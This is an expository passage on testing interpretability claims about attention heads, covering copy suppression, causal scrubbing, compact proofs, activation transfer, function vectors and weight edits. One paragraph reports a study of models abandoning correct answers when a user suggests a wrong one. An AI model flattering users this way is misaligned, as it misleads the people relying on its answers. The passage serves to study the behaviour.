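The explanation covered 76.9% of head 10.7's effect. With only the OV restriction, it covered 81.1%, and with only the QK restriction, 95.2%. Most of the loss therefore comes from reducing each vector to a single direction rather than from ignoring tokens that the model does not predict. In the 1% of positions where removing the head changed the predictions most, the explanation covered 88.1% of the effect.

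### What 76.9% means

The 76.9% measures how closely the restricted head reproduces the full head's direct effect on the predictions, not the share of texts on which the head performs copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues got different figures when they used the loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. The explanation covered 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when they averaged the size of the change at each position, ignoring its sign.

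These figures differ because the head's helpful and harmful effects partly cancel. Suppose removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 at one position and lowers it by 0.2 at another. The net change is 0.1, but the absolute changes add up to 0.5. An explanation can reproduce the net change well while getting many individual positions wrong. Head 10.7 made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better, so many of its effects could cancel in this way.

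The 76.9% score is also less impressive when compared with the scores of other heads. McDougall and colleagues applied the same kind of ablation to every head in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%, and most of those are not suppression heads. Part of the score may therefore reflect something late heads have in common, such as writing mainly along the directions of tokens that the model already predicts.

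The preserving ablation also leaves the head's real attention weights in place for the tokens it keeps. If the head puts 0.6 of its attention on "love" in one sentence and 0.05 in another, the ablation reuses those weights, so it doesn't test an explanation of them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain precisely when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a token.

They tested this missing part by recomputing the attention pattern. For each earlier token, they used only the part of the current residual stream that lay along that token's unembedding vector. This recovered 25% of the effect, even without the OV restriction. They then included the directions of related words and learned a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, which raised the figure to 61%. Because that improvement relied on extra parameters fitted to data, it is weaker evidence that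 the original explanation was correct.

Many of the remaining failures involved capitalised words. McDougall and colleagues think the head is still doing copy suppression in these cases, rather than an unrelated job, and that the projection misses it. But in IOI, the name movers also write a component perpendicular to the predicted name's unembedding vector, and it affects head 10.7's attention slightly more than the parallel component does. McDougall and colleagues do not know what the perpendicular component represents. The evidence therefore supports the role of copy suppression much better than it supports a complete account of what triggers it.

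The 76.9% figure also applies only to this head in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found heads that behave similarly in other models, including Llama-2, but the effects were weaker in larger models, and the researchers did not work out the mechanism there. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found heads that attend to a repeated name and lower its logit in three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. The same pattern can have a different function. In the small models of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head cannot read the copying head's output, so, unlike head 10.7, it cannot be responding to a copied prediction.

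### Replacing attention with a program

Coverage tests can also assess explanations of attention patterns alone. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model summaries of where each head attended in simple stories and had it write short Python programs to predict the attention pattern from the text. They then assigned each head the best-fitting program from all those written for heads in the same model.

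Intersection over union measures the fit between the real attention weights and the program's predictions. It adds up the smaller of the two weights for every pair of positions and divides by the sum of the larger ones. If the real weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0, the score is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54. The average score was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

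Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs in place of the real attention patterns, starting with the heads whose patterns the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average across the three models. In TinyLlama, however, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them, so a small rise in perplexity may not show that the programs capture what those heads do. Hayes and colleagues think that most of these heads were attention sinks that contributed little.

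A program that always attends to the first token can fit an idle head almost perfectly without explaining anything the model needs. In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs did better than deleting them once more than a quarter of the heads were replaced. In the other two models, it did better at every level tested. That advantage is better evidence of coverage than the small increase in perplexity.

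These programs replace only the attention weights, so even a perfect replacement would leave the heads' OV circuits unexplained.

### Causal scrubbing

The preserving ablation suits one explanation of one head. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a general procedure for testing explanations that involve several components. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram showing which parts of the model matter and what information each carries. The procedure then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is correct.

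If a component is irrelevant according to the explanation, causal scrubbing replaces its activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. If the component is supposed to check only whether a number is greater than 3, the procedure can replace its activation for 5 with its activation for 8, but not for 2. The procedure makes all these replacements at once, including those in earlier parts of the model, and measures how much of the original performance remains.

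Redwood Research prefers random replacements to zeros or averages because random values keep the normal variation in a component's output while breaking its connection to the current input. Breaking only that connection matches the claim that the component carries no relevant information.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads, and head 0.0 looked like the previous-token head that supplies their keys. The researchers evaluated the model after tokens where induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the two induction heads received a random other text. They scored each explanation by how much of this gap of 0.053 it restored:

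loss recovered = (0.213 − scrubbed loss) / 0.053

In the simple account of induction, the queries and values come from token embeddings and the keys come from the previous-token head. This account recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then allowed the heads to use more information. The table shows the percentage recovered when they scrubbed the inputs to the queries, keys or values alone, or to all three.

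| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Also uses what first-layer heads typically write about the current or previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Queries and keys can also depend on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Queries and keys use four first-layer heads without any scrubbing | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
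| The previous-token head also has "typical" and "atypical" positions | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

Errors in the three inputs compound. The simple account recovers 51% for queries, 79% for keys and 90% for values, and its overall score is close to the product of the three (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36).

The refinements also show what the simple account left out. An induction head often matches more than one token. The name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so when the name appears again, the head can match both "D" and "urs" before it predicts "ley". The previous-token head also does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

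Leaving four heads unscrubbed recovered 91%, the highest score, but only because the explanation included very little about what those heads do. The last explanation was more specific and recovered 89%, and the researchers preferred that kind of explanation. A coverage score therefore needs to be read together with how much the explanation rules out. An explanation in which everything counts as relevant would score 100%.

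### Objections to causal scrubbing

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* shows that a false explanation can recover all of a model's performance. In one example, the inputs are two bits and the right answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The model returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. To test the false explanation that the model uses only the second bit, causal scrubbing replaces the first bit at random. This changes many individual answers, but the model is still right half the time, so the average loss is unchanged and the explanation scores 100%.

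Such cancellation is more likely when the model performs badly, because the replacements can then improve some answers while making others worse. The post recommends checking the loss on individual examples. Another option is to compare the full predictions, as McDougall and colleagues did using the KL divergence. But a reply to the post points out that this would also penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise in the model, which may not matter for the behaviour under study. A third proposal is to let an adversary choose the most damaging replacements that the explanation permits.

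Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two explanations that give the same results on all the available data. For positive numbers, checking whether x is greater than y always gives the same answer as checking whether 1/x is less than 1/y. An explanation that treats the whole calculation as one step would pass the test regardless of which comparison the model makes. Similarly, if two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a head detects.

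Redwood Research acknowledges that an explanation can also score too well by ignoring components that suppress a behaviour. In IOI, for example, scrubbing the negative name movers could stop them from suppressing the right answer. The name movers would then seem to account for more of the model's performance than they do.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that it was unclear what scores such as 20% or 50% mean. An explanation with such a score might be mostly right with minor gaps, or too incomplete to be useful. Shlegeris suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs on which the model fails. Neel Nanda was enthusiastic about the method but worried that its standard for a legitimate circuit might be too strict. Both concerns apply to the 35% for induction. That score means the simple account is seriously incomplete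 for these two heads, but its main idea may still be right.

### Proving how accurate a model must be

Preserving ablations and causal scrubbing test a model on a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over every possible input. They calculated this bound from the weights, which makes it the strictest check of an explanation at the level of parameters.

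In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. The weights suggested that the head simply attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 increased its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4.

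The model has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running it on all of them gives its exact accuracy. But this requires no explanation of how the model works, and it quickly becomes impossible for larger models. Gross and colleagues therefore judged a proof by how little computation it needed and how close its bound came to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to grade an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

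| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use the separation into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use the mechanism found in the weights | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof in the second row uses simplified versions of each input, which contain only the input's largest number, its last number and at most one other. Because attention takes a weighted average, a model that is right on all of these versions must also be right on the input itself. Checking only the simplified versions cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and still proves an accuracy of 95.31%.

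The proof in the third row assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes whatever values would do the most harm, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. Suppose the explained part of the model gives the right answer a lead of 5 logits over the next-best answer. The model must be right if the unexplained parts can change that lead by at most 4, but if they could change it by 6, the proof counts the input as an error, even if the real model gets it right. The true accuracy can therefore be much higher than the proven one.

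Understanding the model better can make these worst cases less extreme. Suppose the lead is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number y. When y is 0, both parts are 0, and when y is 10, they are 10 and −10. The sum is 0 in both cases, but adding the worst value of each part gives 0 + (−10) = −10. A researcher who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can add its average for each y to the first part before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the proven accuracy in the third row fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

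Gross and colleagues also found that the bounds tended to be tighter in models that matched the explanation more closely. They approximated the QK circuit by a single direction that represents the size of a number. Proofs of the same length usually gave tighter bounds in models where this direction was more dominant.

The main obstacle to using such proofs on larger models is the way small errors combine. Gross and colleagues approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, with a small error in each, but had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. Their estimate of the total error was therefore orders of magnitude too large, which made the bound useless. A deep model has many more places where errors could combine. The proofs also did not simplify the OV circuit much, because the researchers did not understand in detail how its matrices produce copying.

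### Later work on proofs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare competing explanations. The team trained 100 small networks, without attention heads, to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. An earlier explanation of such networks had seemed compatible with experiments that intervened on their activations. When Wu and colleagues turned that explanation into a proof, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for every network.

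The researchers' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and checking it took about a third of the time needed to run every input. For most of the others, the guarantee was 0%. Many of those networks had a structure that did not fit the explanation, so the failed proofs exposed gaps in their understanding of the networks.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier intervention experiments on a network for which the old explanation could not be right. The results went in the same direction as before, so those experiments had been weak evidence for the explanation. But a poor bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have made assumptions that were too pessimistic. The old explanation had identified real properties of individual neurons, though it did not explain how the neurons worked together.

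*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends this work to an MLP that earlier explanations did not examine. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's for every input within a continuous range. They can also prove this for every value the deleted components could take over such a range, rather than for a few sampled replacements. Their experiments used image models, and the guarantee covers which components are sufficient but not what each one does.

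*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes designing models so that software can verify narrow claims about their circuits or find a counterexample. Such guarantees are not yet possible for ordinary language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that the accuracy proofs and the circuit guarantees still work only on small models.

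## Testing a claimed role on new prompts and by editing weights

A claim about a head's role predicts how the head will behave on prompts that weren't used to form the claim. If a head is a name mover, for example, it should also move names in sentences unlike the original templates. But a correct prediction is weak evidence if other explanations of the head predict the same thing. Causal validation means intervening on the head to test a prediction that follows from the claimed role but not from other explanations.

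New prompts can sometimes distinguish between rival explanations of a head's role without an intervention. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, a very small language model, one head put an average of 0.76 of its attention on the word that settles the meaning. That word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would have shown much the same pattern. When the researchers inserted a filler phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mainly to "of", while a second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". But when a verb settled the meaning, as in "He swung the bat", an almost entirely different set of heads attended to it. So even the second head has a narrower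 role than the name "disambiguation head" suggests.

### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke separates four findings that researchers might offer in support of a role:

- Necessity: ablating the head damages the behaviour.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the head's activation what the prompt asks for, such as addition or subtraction.
- Same-prompt repair: restoring the head's original activation undoes the damage from ablating it.
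- Cross-prompt transfer: moving the activation from a prompt that asks for one computation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model carry out the first.

A head that only kept the question's wording available to later layers could pass the first three tests. Removing it would damage the model's performance, and its activation would differ between addition and subtraction prompts because the words differ. Restoring its activation at every position would repair the damage whatever the head did, since this brings back the original run. The repair is informative only if the researcher restores the activation at some positions, not all, because that shows where the model needs the head.

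### Moving a head's state into another prompt

Quirke applied these tests to instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The five task families, with 25 prompts each, were arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. For each family, Quirke zeroed one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much more they mattered for that family than for any other. A sixth family of factual questions brought the total to 18 combinations of model and family. In 13 of them, ablating the top five heads clearly harmed performance on the target family more than on the others.

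A classifier could identify the task family from these heads with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93. But randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families as well or better, so the classifier's success did little to distinguish the selected heads from others.

The clock-time prompts in Qwen show how the remaining tests can give conflicting results. Ablating the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The drop for other prompt families was at most 0.486 nats. For the leading head, 0.0, restoring the original activation at the prompt positions reversed 82% of the drop, while restoring it at the answer positions reversed only 6%, so this head matters mainly while the model processes the question.

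If the head causes later layers to add, copying its state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should shift the model's answer towards the sum. Suppose the source prompt asks for the time 2 hours after 5:00, and the target prompt asks for the time 2 hours before it. The patch should then raise the probability of 7:00 relative to 3:00. In Quirke's experiment, the patch raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability.

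On its own, this would look like a successful transfer of addition, but Quirke compared such patches with several controls.

| Control | Activation inserted into the target | What a large effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | From a prompt with the same operation but different wording or details | The patch moves general content from the source prompt |
| Same answer | From a prompt with a different operation but the same answer | The patch moves information linked to the answer |
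| Same prompt | The target's own activation | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
| Matched random | A random change of the same size | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |

The decisive test was the same-computation control, in which the source prompt might ask for the time 1 hour before 5:00. A state that means only "subtract" would not favor that prompt's answer, 4:00, over the correct 3:00. Yet same-computation patches raised the source's answer by 1.338 nats, more than the patch from an addition prompt did. Answers in the wrong format rose too. The head was moving broad information about the source prompt, which is unsurprising in the first layer, where a head's only inputs are the tokens themselves.

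Quirke ran the full transfer test in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family. Eight heads or sets of heads in the main results showed strong repair at the prompt positions, but none transferred a computation cleanly, and some transfers had almost no effect. For head 25.12 in Mistral, restoring the prompt positions repaired all the damage on date questions, but moving its state into another date prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001 nats.

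Head 23.12 in Qwen failed in a different way. It was the leading head for arithmetic, but restoring its activation at the answer positions repaired all the damage. In a larger set of prompts, ablating it lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on other tasks. It would therefore be wrong to call it an arithmetic head, even though it passed the original screen.

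### Could the test have detected a transfer?

A failed transfer is more informative if the same method works when a transferable state is known to exist. Quirke therefore ran two positive controls. In the first, Quirke added a function vector, a direction that represents a task, to Qwen's residual stream. This raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 on comparison prompts that did not specify which comparison to make, but success stayed at 0.00 when the prompt specified the opposite comparison.

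For the second control, Quirke trained a two-layer model three times to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. In one of the models, a compact state in the residual stream specified the operation. Adding the difference between the two operations' average states made the model switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the most effective random change of the same size. The other two models had no such state to test.

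Neither control shows that the method could detect an instruction carried by a single attention head in a large model when the prompt contains the opposite instruction, so Quirke does not conclude that transferable states are absent. The study also used fixed templates, did not test MLPs or larger models, and lacks complete error margins for the head transfers.

Another experiment tested a direction in the residual stream instead of a head. In Qwen, the direction separating plus from minus in (a ± b) × c was easy to decode, but adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. Zero successes in 32 attempts rules out a success rate above about 11% at the 95% level, but a smaller effect is still possible.

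### When transfer is a fair demand

A head can fail a transfer test even when the claim about its role is correct. Suppose a researcher moves the output of name mover 9.9 from a prompt whose answer is "John" into one whose answer is "Alice". The moved output would favour "John", because the head writes the name it has copied, not an instruction to copy names. A fairer test would give the model new names in new sentences and check whether the head copies the right one.

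Transfer is a good test of a different claim, that a head's output signals to later layers which computation to perform. But the target prompt still contains its own instruction, which other heads may still pass on. The patched head might carry "add" and have its effect outweighed by theirs. This is a realistic possibility, since the function vector failed against an explicit opposite cue. A controlled success is therefore strong evidence that the head carries the instruction, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it does not.

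### Function vectors

Transfer can work when several heads supply the state together. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They inserted each average into prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrated any task, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer.

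For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector for task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

v_t = Σ_h (average output of head h on prompts for task t)

They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, in a layer about a third of the way through the model. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

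| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Adding the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream instead raised accuracy on prompts without examples to only 9.5%, so selecting the heads made a large difference. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as 'The word "x", means', the vector for opposites raised the share of completions containing the opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

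This is good evidence that the selected heads jointly carry information about the task. It does not show that each head carries all of it, or that the information does not depend on how the prompt presents the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when they come from prompts in different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The heads that represent a concept similarly across formats are mostly different from those with the largest causal effect. Transfer also varies between models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports failing to get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 on prompts without examples.

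Transfer can also succeed when decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 12 tasks in six models and found cases where a function vector produced the right answer although the unembedding matrix could not decode that answer at any layer. The opposite pattern, in which the answer was decodable but the vector failed to produce it, occurred in only 3 of 72 task-model combinations. These results do not contradict Quirke, who trained classifiers to recognise the requested task rather than decoding the final answer with the model's own unembedding matrix. A report of decodability therefore needs to state what was decoded and how.

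### Shuffled tokens and random heads

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used transfer to study how models learn a rule from examples. Each example had three arbitrary tokens, and the third repeated either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). An earlier study described three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads convert tokens into positions in the pattern, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern, and retrieval heads fetch the token for the answer.

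Wessel took activations from prompts with ten examples and patched them into the model's runs on prompts with one example or none. In one control, the source prompt followed the same rule as the target prompt but shared no tokens with it, so patching a head should help only if the head carries the rule rather than just the answer token. In another control, Wessel patched the same number of heads from outside the circuit. The table shows accuracy on the ABA rule in Gemma 2-2B.

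| Heads patched | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| All three groups (no abstraction heads without examples) | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Symbolic induction heads, same tokens | 70.5% | 31.0% |
| Symbolic induction heads, different tokens | 54.0% | 23.0% |
| Retrieval heads | 67.0% | 17.5% |
| Random heads | 9.0% | 0.5% |

With one example, the symbolic induction heads produced about 69% of their usual gain when the source used different tokens, which is strong evidence that they carry information about the rule. Some of their effect also depends on the particular tokens, at least in Gemma, but in Llama 3.1-8B accuracy was 83% with either source. The retrieval heads' large effect is less informative, because their outputs may contain the answer itself.

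Wessel also built function vectors for the two rules and predicted that if a vector replaces the output of the symbolic induction heads, it should work without those heads but still need the retrieval heads. On ABB prompts without examples, the vector raised accuracy from 11% to 89%. Accuracy stayed at 89% when Wessel ablated the symbolic induction heads but fell to 29% when the retrieval heads were ablated. On ABA, the vector raised accuracy to 86%, and the same ablations reduced it to 65% and 13%, so the vector only partly replaced the symbolic induction heads' output.

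The vector had to be scaled to 25 times its natural size to have this effect. Random vectors of the same enlarged length did not help, so general disturbance cannot explain the result. At its natural size, however, the vector raised ABA accuracy only from 1% to 2%.

These prompts also posed an easier problem than Quirke's, because a prompt without examples contains no competing rule and the single example followed the same rule as the source.

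### Editing a head's weights

A researcher can change a head's weight matrices and run the model normally, instead of replacing the head's activation. The edit then applies to every prompt and position. The earlier edit to head 1.5's score map was not a test of this kind, because the edited model never ran.

By the attention formulas, multiplying a head's W_OV by α scales its output on every text by α and leaves its attention pattern unchanged. If the head directly adds 1.2 to a logit difference, it should add 0.6 with α = 0.5 and −1.2 with α = −1, as long as the scale of the final layer normalisation stays fixed. The total change in the logit difference may be different, because the edit can also change the outputs of later components.

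Scaling the whole of W_OV mainly tests whether a head is involved in a behavior, but a more selective edit can test how it contributes. For head 9.9, one could reverse only the part of W_OV that makes names raise their own logits. If this part does the copying, the head should now lower the logit of the name it attends to, while its effects on other tokens stay roughly the same. Merullo and colleagues made this kind of selective edit when they removed single components from the S-inhibition heads. Researchers can also edit parts of weight matrices that span several heads.

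Before running the edited model, the researcher should write down the expected direction and rough size of the change, and which inputs it should not affect. Side effects to measure include loss on ordinary text, accuracy on unrelated tasks and changes in later heads. An equally large edit to another head in the same layer helps show whether the effect is specific to the head being tested.

Rivière and Trott edited the query and key matrices of their two candidate heads in Pythia-14M, either setting them to zero or resetting them to the values they had after the first training step. Zeroing them stopped attention from depending on the words but left the heads' value and output matrices unchanged. They measured R², the share of variation in human judgments of word meaning that the model's vectors could explain, which was only 0.15 in the finished model. Across training, editing the candidate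 heads lowered R² more than making the same edit to other heads in the layer, by about 0.03 for zeroing and 0.05 for resetting.

In Pythia-410M, the selected heads attended to the decisive word across a wider range of sentences, but editing them had a tiny effect. The extra fall in R² averaged about 0.001, and there was none in the best-performing layer. A role can therefore look general on new prompts and still matter little to the outcome, perhaps because other heads do the same thing. Rivière and Trott tested the edits only on the original type of sentence, so the experiment does not show how selective the damage was.

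*Keel* (2026) provides a simpler example, in which an AI system edited a small vision-language model that often got stuck in repetitive reasoning. Multiplying one head's output weights by 0.5 lowered accuracy on diagnostic questions by 7.81 points, and multiplying them by 1.5 raised it by the same amount. Strengthening the neighbouring head to the same degree lowered accuracy. The opposite effects of weakening and strengthening the first head are good evidence that it matters, but weaker evidence for its proposed role of preventing loops, since accuracy could rise for other reasons. The AI system had already rejected several other candidates, which makes a lucky result more likely.

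Copying weights from one model into another tests whether those weights explain a difference in the models' behaviour. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Replacing the outputs of eight heads with the outputs they produce when there is no suggestion reversed 69% to 92% of these changes in three models, compared with at most 8% for random heads. If alignment training had built the behaviour into such heads, replacing their query and output weights in an aligned model with the base model's should have changed the behaviour.

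Copying the heads' weights made hardly any difference. As a positive control, Gupta and colleagues copied the early layers of a fine-tuned model into its base model. This did increase the behaviour, so the null result was not simply a failure of weight copying. The null result shows that the difference does not lie in these heads' weights. But the copied heads still read inputs from the receiving model's other layers, so alignment may have changed what they receive.

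Edits to single heads often have small effects, so researchers also need to check that the measurements are repeatable. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026, *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*) removed one direction from each head's output and measured the change in loss on two separate sets of 64 passages. The two rankings of heads correlated at 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.42 in Pythia-160M. With that much noise, a weak relation between a head's supposed role and the effect of editing it would be hard to interpret.

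### Fixing predictions in advance

A researcher who tries many heads, prompts and edits will eventually find some that fit a story. The Predict-Intervene-Validate procedure, which Bugaud proposed in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), tries to prevent this in three stages:

1. Derive a prediction from the mechanism, fix the criteria for success, and only then generate the test data.
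2. Intervene on the mechanism, using controls and several strengths of intervention.
3. Test the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud demonstrated the procedure on Elman networks, which are early recurrent networks without attention heads. On 300 newly trained networks, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.97. At a threshold chosen in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the true cases. Editing the weights of the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. The same process rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses, which suggests that passing it is informative.

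The procedure is designed for claims about populations, such as many trained networks. A claim about head 9.9 concerns one head in one model, so the natural population would be prompts. A researcher could list new sentence types and predict the effect of an edit before testing every type on the list, but the result would not show that other models have a similar head.

### Stating assumptions and matching claims to evidence

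Lin and Liu argue in *Position* that papers making causal claims should disclose the assumptions behind them. They ask authors to:

- state in the abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the method that is supposed to establish it
- list the assumptions in a separate section
- test at least one assumption, or explain what would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed

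For the IOI circuit, the list would include completeness, the absence of dormant pathways, and a logit difference that captures the behaviour of interest.

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them partially. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but it adds little because the coders read only abstracts and basic information about each paper, not the main text.

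*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching claims to three levels of evidence. Observations can show that a head's activation correlates with a behaviour. Interventions can show that changing the head changes the behaviour on average. Counterfactual claims concern what would have happened on a particular prompt if the head had been different.

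In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that the wording of 53.5% of claims could suggest a higher level of claim than the method supported. Language models did most of the annotation, and the coding rules treated words such as "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims. The figure fell to 47.0% when cases that rested only on such conventional wording were left out. Joshi and colleagues say that the figure measures the risk of misreading, not how many findings are wrong.

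Counterfactual claims are easier to test for attention heads than for most subjects of causal research. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one head ablated and see exactly what the model would have done under that intervention. The researcher still has to decide what to replace the head's output with and whether to let later components respond to the change, and the result can depend on both choices.

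Lin and Liu consider the objection that interpretability is engineering and does not need a formal causal framework. They reply that their rules apply only to authors who make causal claims. They accept that a required section could become boilerplate and suggest that reviewers look for real tests of the assumptions. Joshi and colleagues consider another objection, which they attribute to Nanda and others, that researchers should judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. They answer that success on one task is useful evidence about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first task and fail on the second.

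## Heads with several roles, and roles spread over several heads

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small has been given three labels. It is a negative name mover in IOI and a copy-suppression head on ordinary text. Ortu and colleagues, who studied prompts that contain a false statement, grouped the head with "factual recall heads" because it lowers the logit of the falsehood. All three labels describe real effects, but "negative name mover" and "factual recall head" describe only how copy suppression appears on particular prompts.

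### The same heads on true statements

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, tested the idea that such heads target falsehoods. A typical prompt is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 small nearly always repeats the false answer. When the researchers multiplied the attention that heads 10.7 and 11.10 pay to the false answer by 10, the model gave the right answer on 5,274 of 10,000 prompts, up from 412 with normal attention.

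The effect also appeared with other sentence wordings. When the false statement had the form "Consider Australia. It…" and the final sentence kept its usual form, the number of correct answers rose from 2,186 to 7,651 with α = 5.

The claim that these heads suppress only falsehoods failed when Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement with a true one. Such heads should do little harm on these prompts, but GPT-2's share of right answers fell below 90% with α = 5 and below 70% with α = 10. Pythia-6.9B's share also fell below 70% with α = 10 when its corresponding heads were strengthened, and the model mostly answered "the" or "also" instead. These heads seem to suppress copied answers whether or not those answers are true.

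The heads also contributed less to recalling facts than the original result suggested. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject already contained the right answer, as in a question about who makes Microsoft Office. With α = 10, the model answered 71% of these prompts correctly, but only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the true nor the false answer.

A factor of 10 can push attention weights above one, which never happens in a normal run, so general damage might explain part of the drop on true statements. As a control, Campregher and colleagues strengthened random heads in the same layers on the original prompts. The model mostly kept repeating the falsehood up to α = 10. This makes general damage less likely, but running the same control on true statements would have tested this more directly.

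Averaging over prompts can also hide what a head does. In Pythia-6.9B, heads 18.10 and 24.5 had almost no average effect on the choice between the true and false answers, but each favoured the true answer for some categories of question and the false one for others. A researcher who ranked heads by their average effect would have ignored both.

### Three behaviours in one head

The copy-suppression label brings several observations under one description. For other heads, no such description may exist. Luger and colleagues examined an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had found to help track the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, the head did three things:

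- From a line break, it attended to the previous line break, which helps the model compute the width of the line.
- From the end of a long word, it attended to the beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- From the last three digits of a year, it attended to the first digit. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", for example.

To check whether these were different behaviours, Luger and colleagues collected the head's query, key and output vectors for pairs of positions where it wrote a lot. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the vectors along the few directions of greatest variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. PCA can mislead, because a direction with a lot of variation need not affect the attention scores, but the clusters matched the attention patterns. The three behaviours also covered most of the examples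 the researchers looked at.

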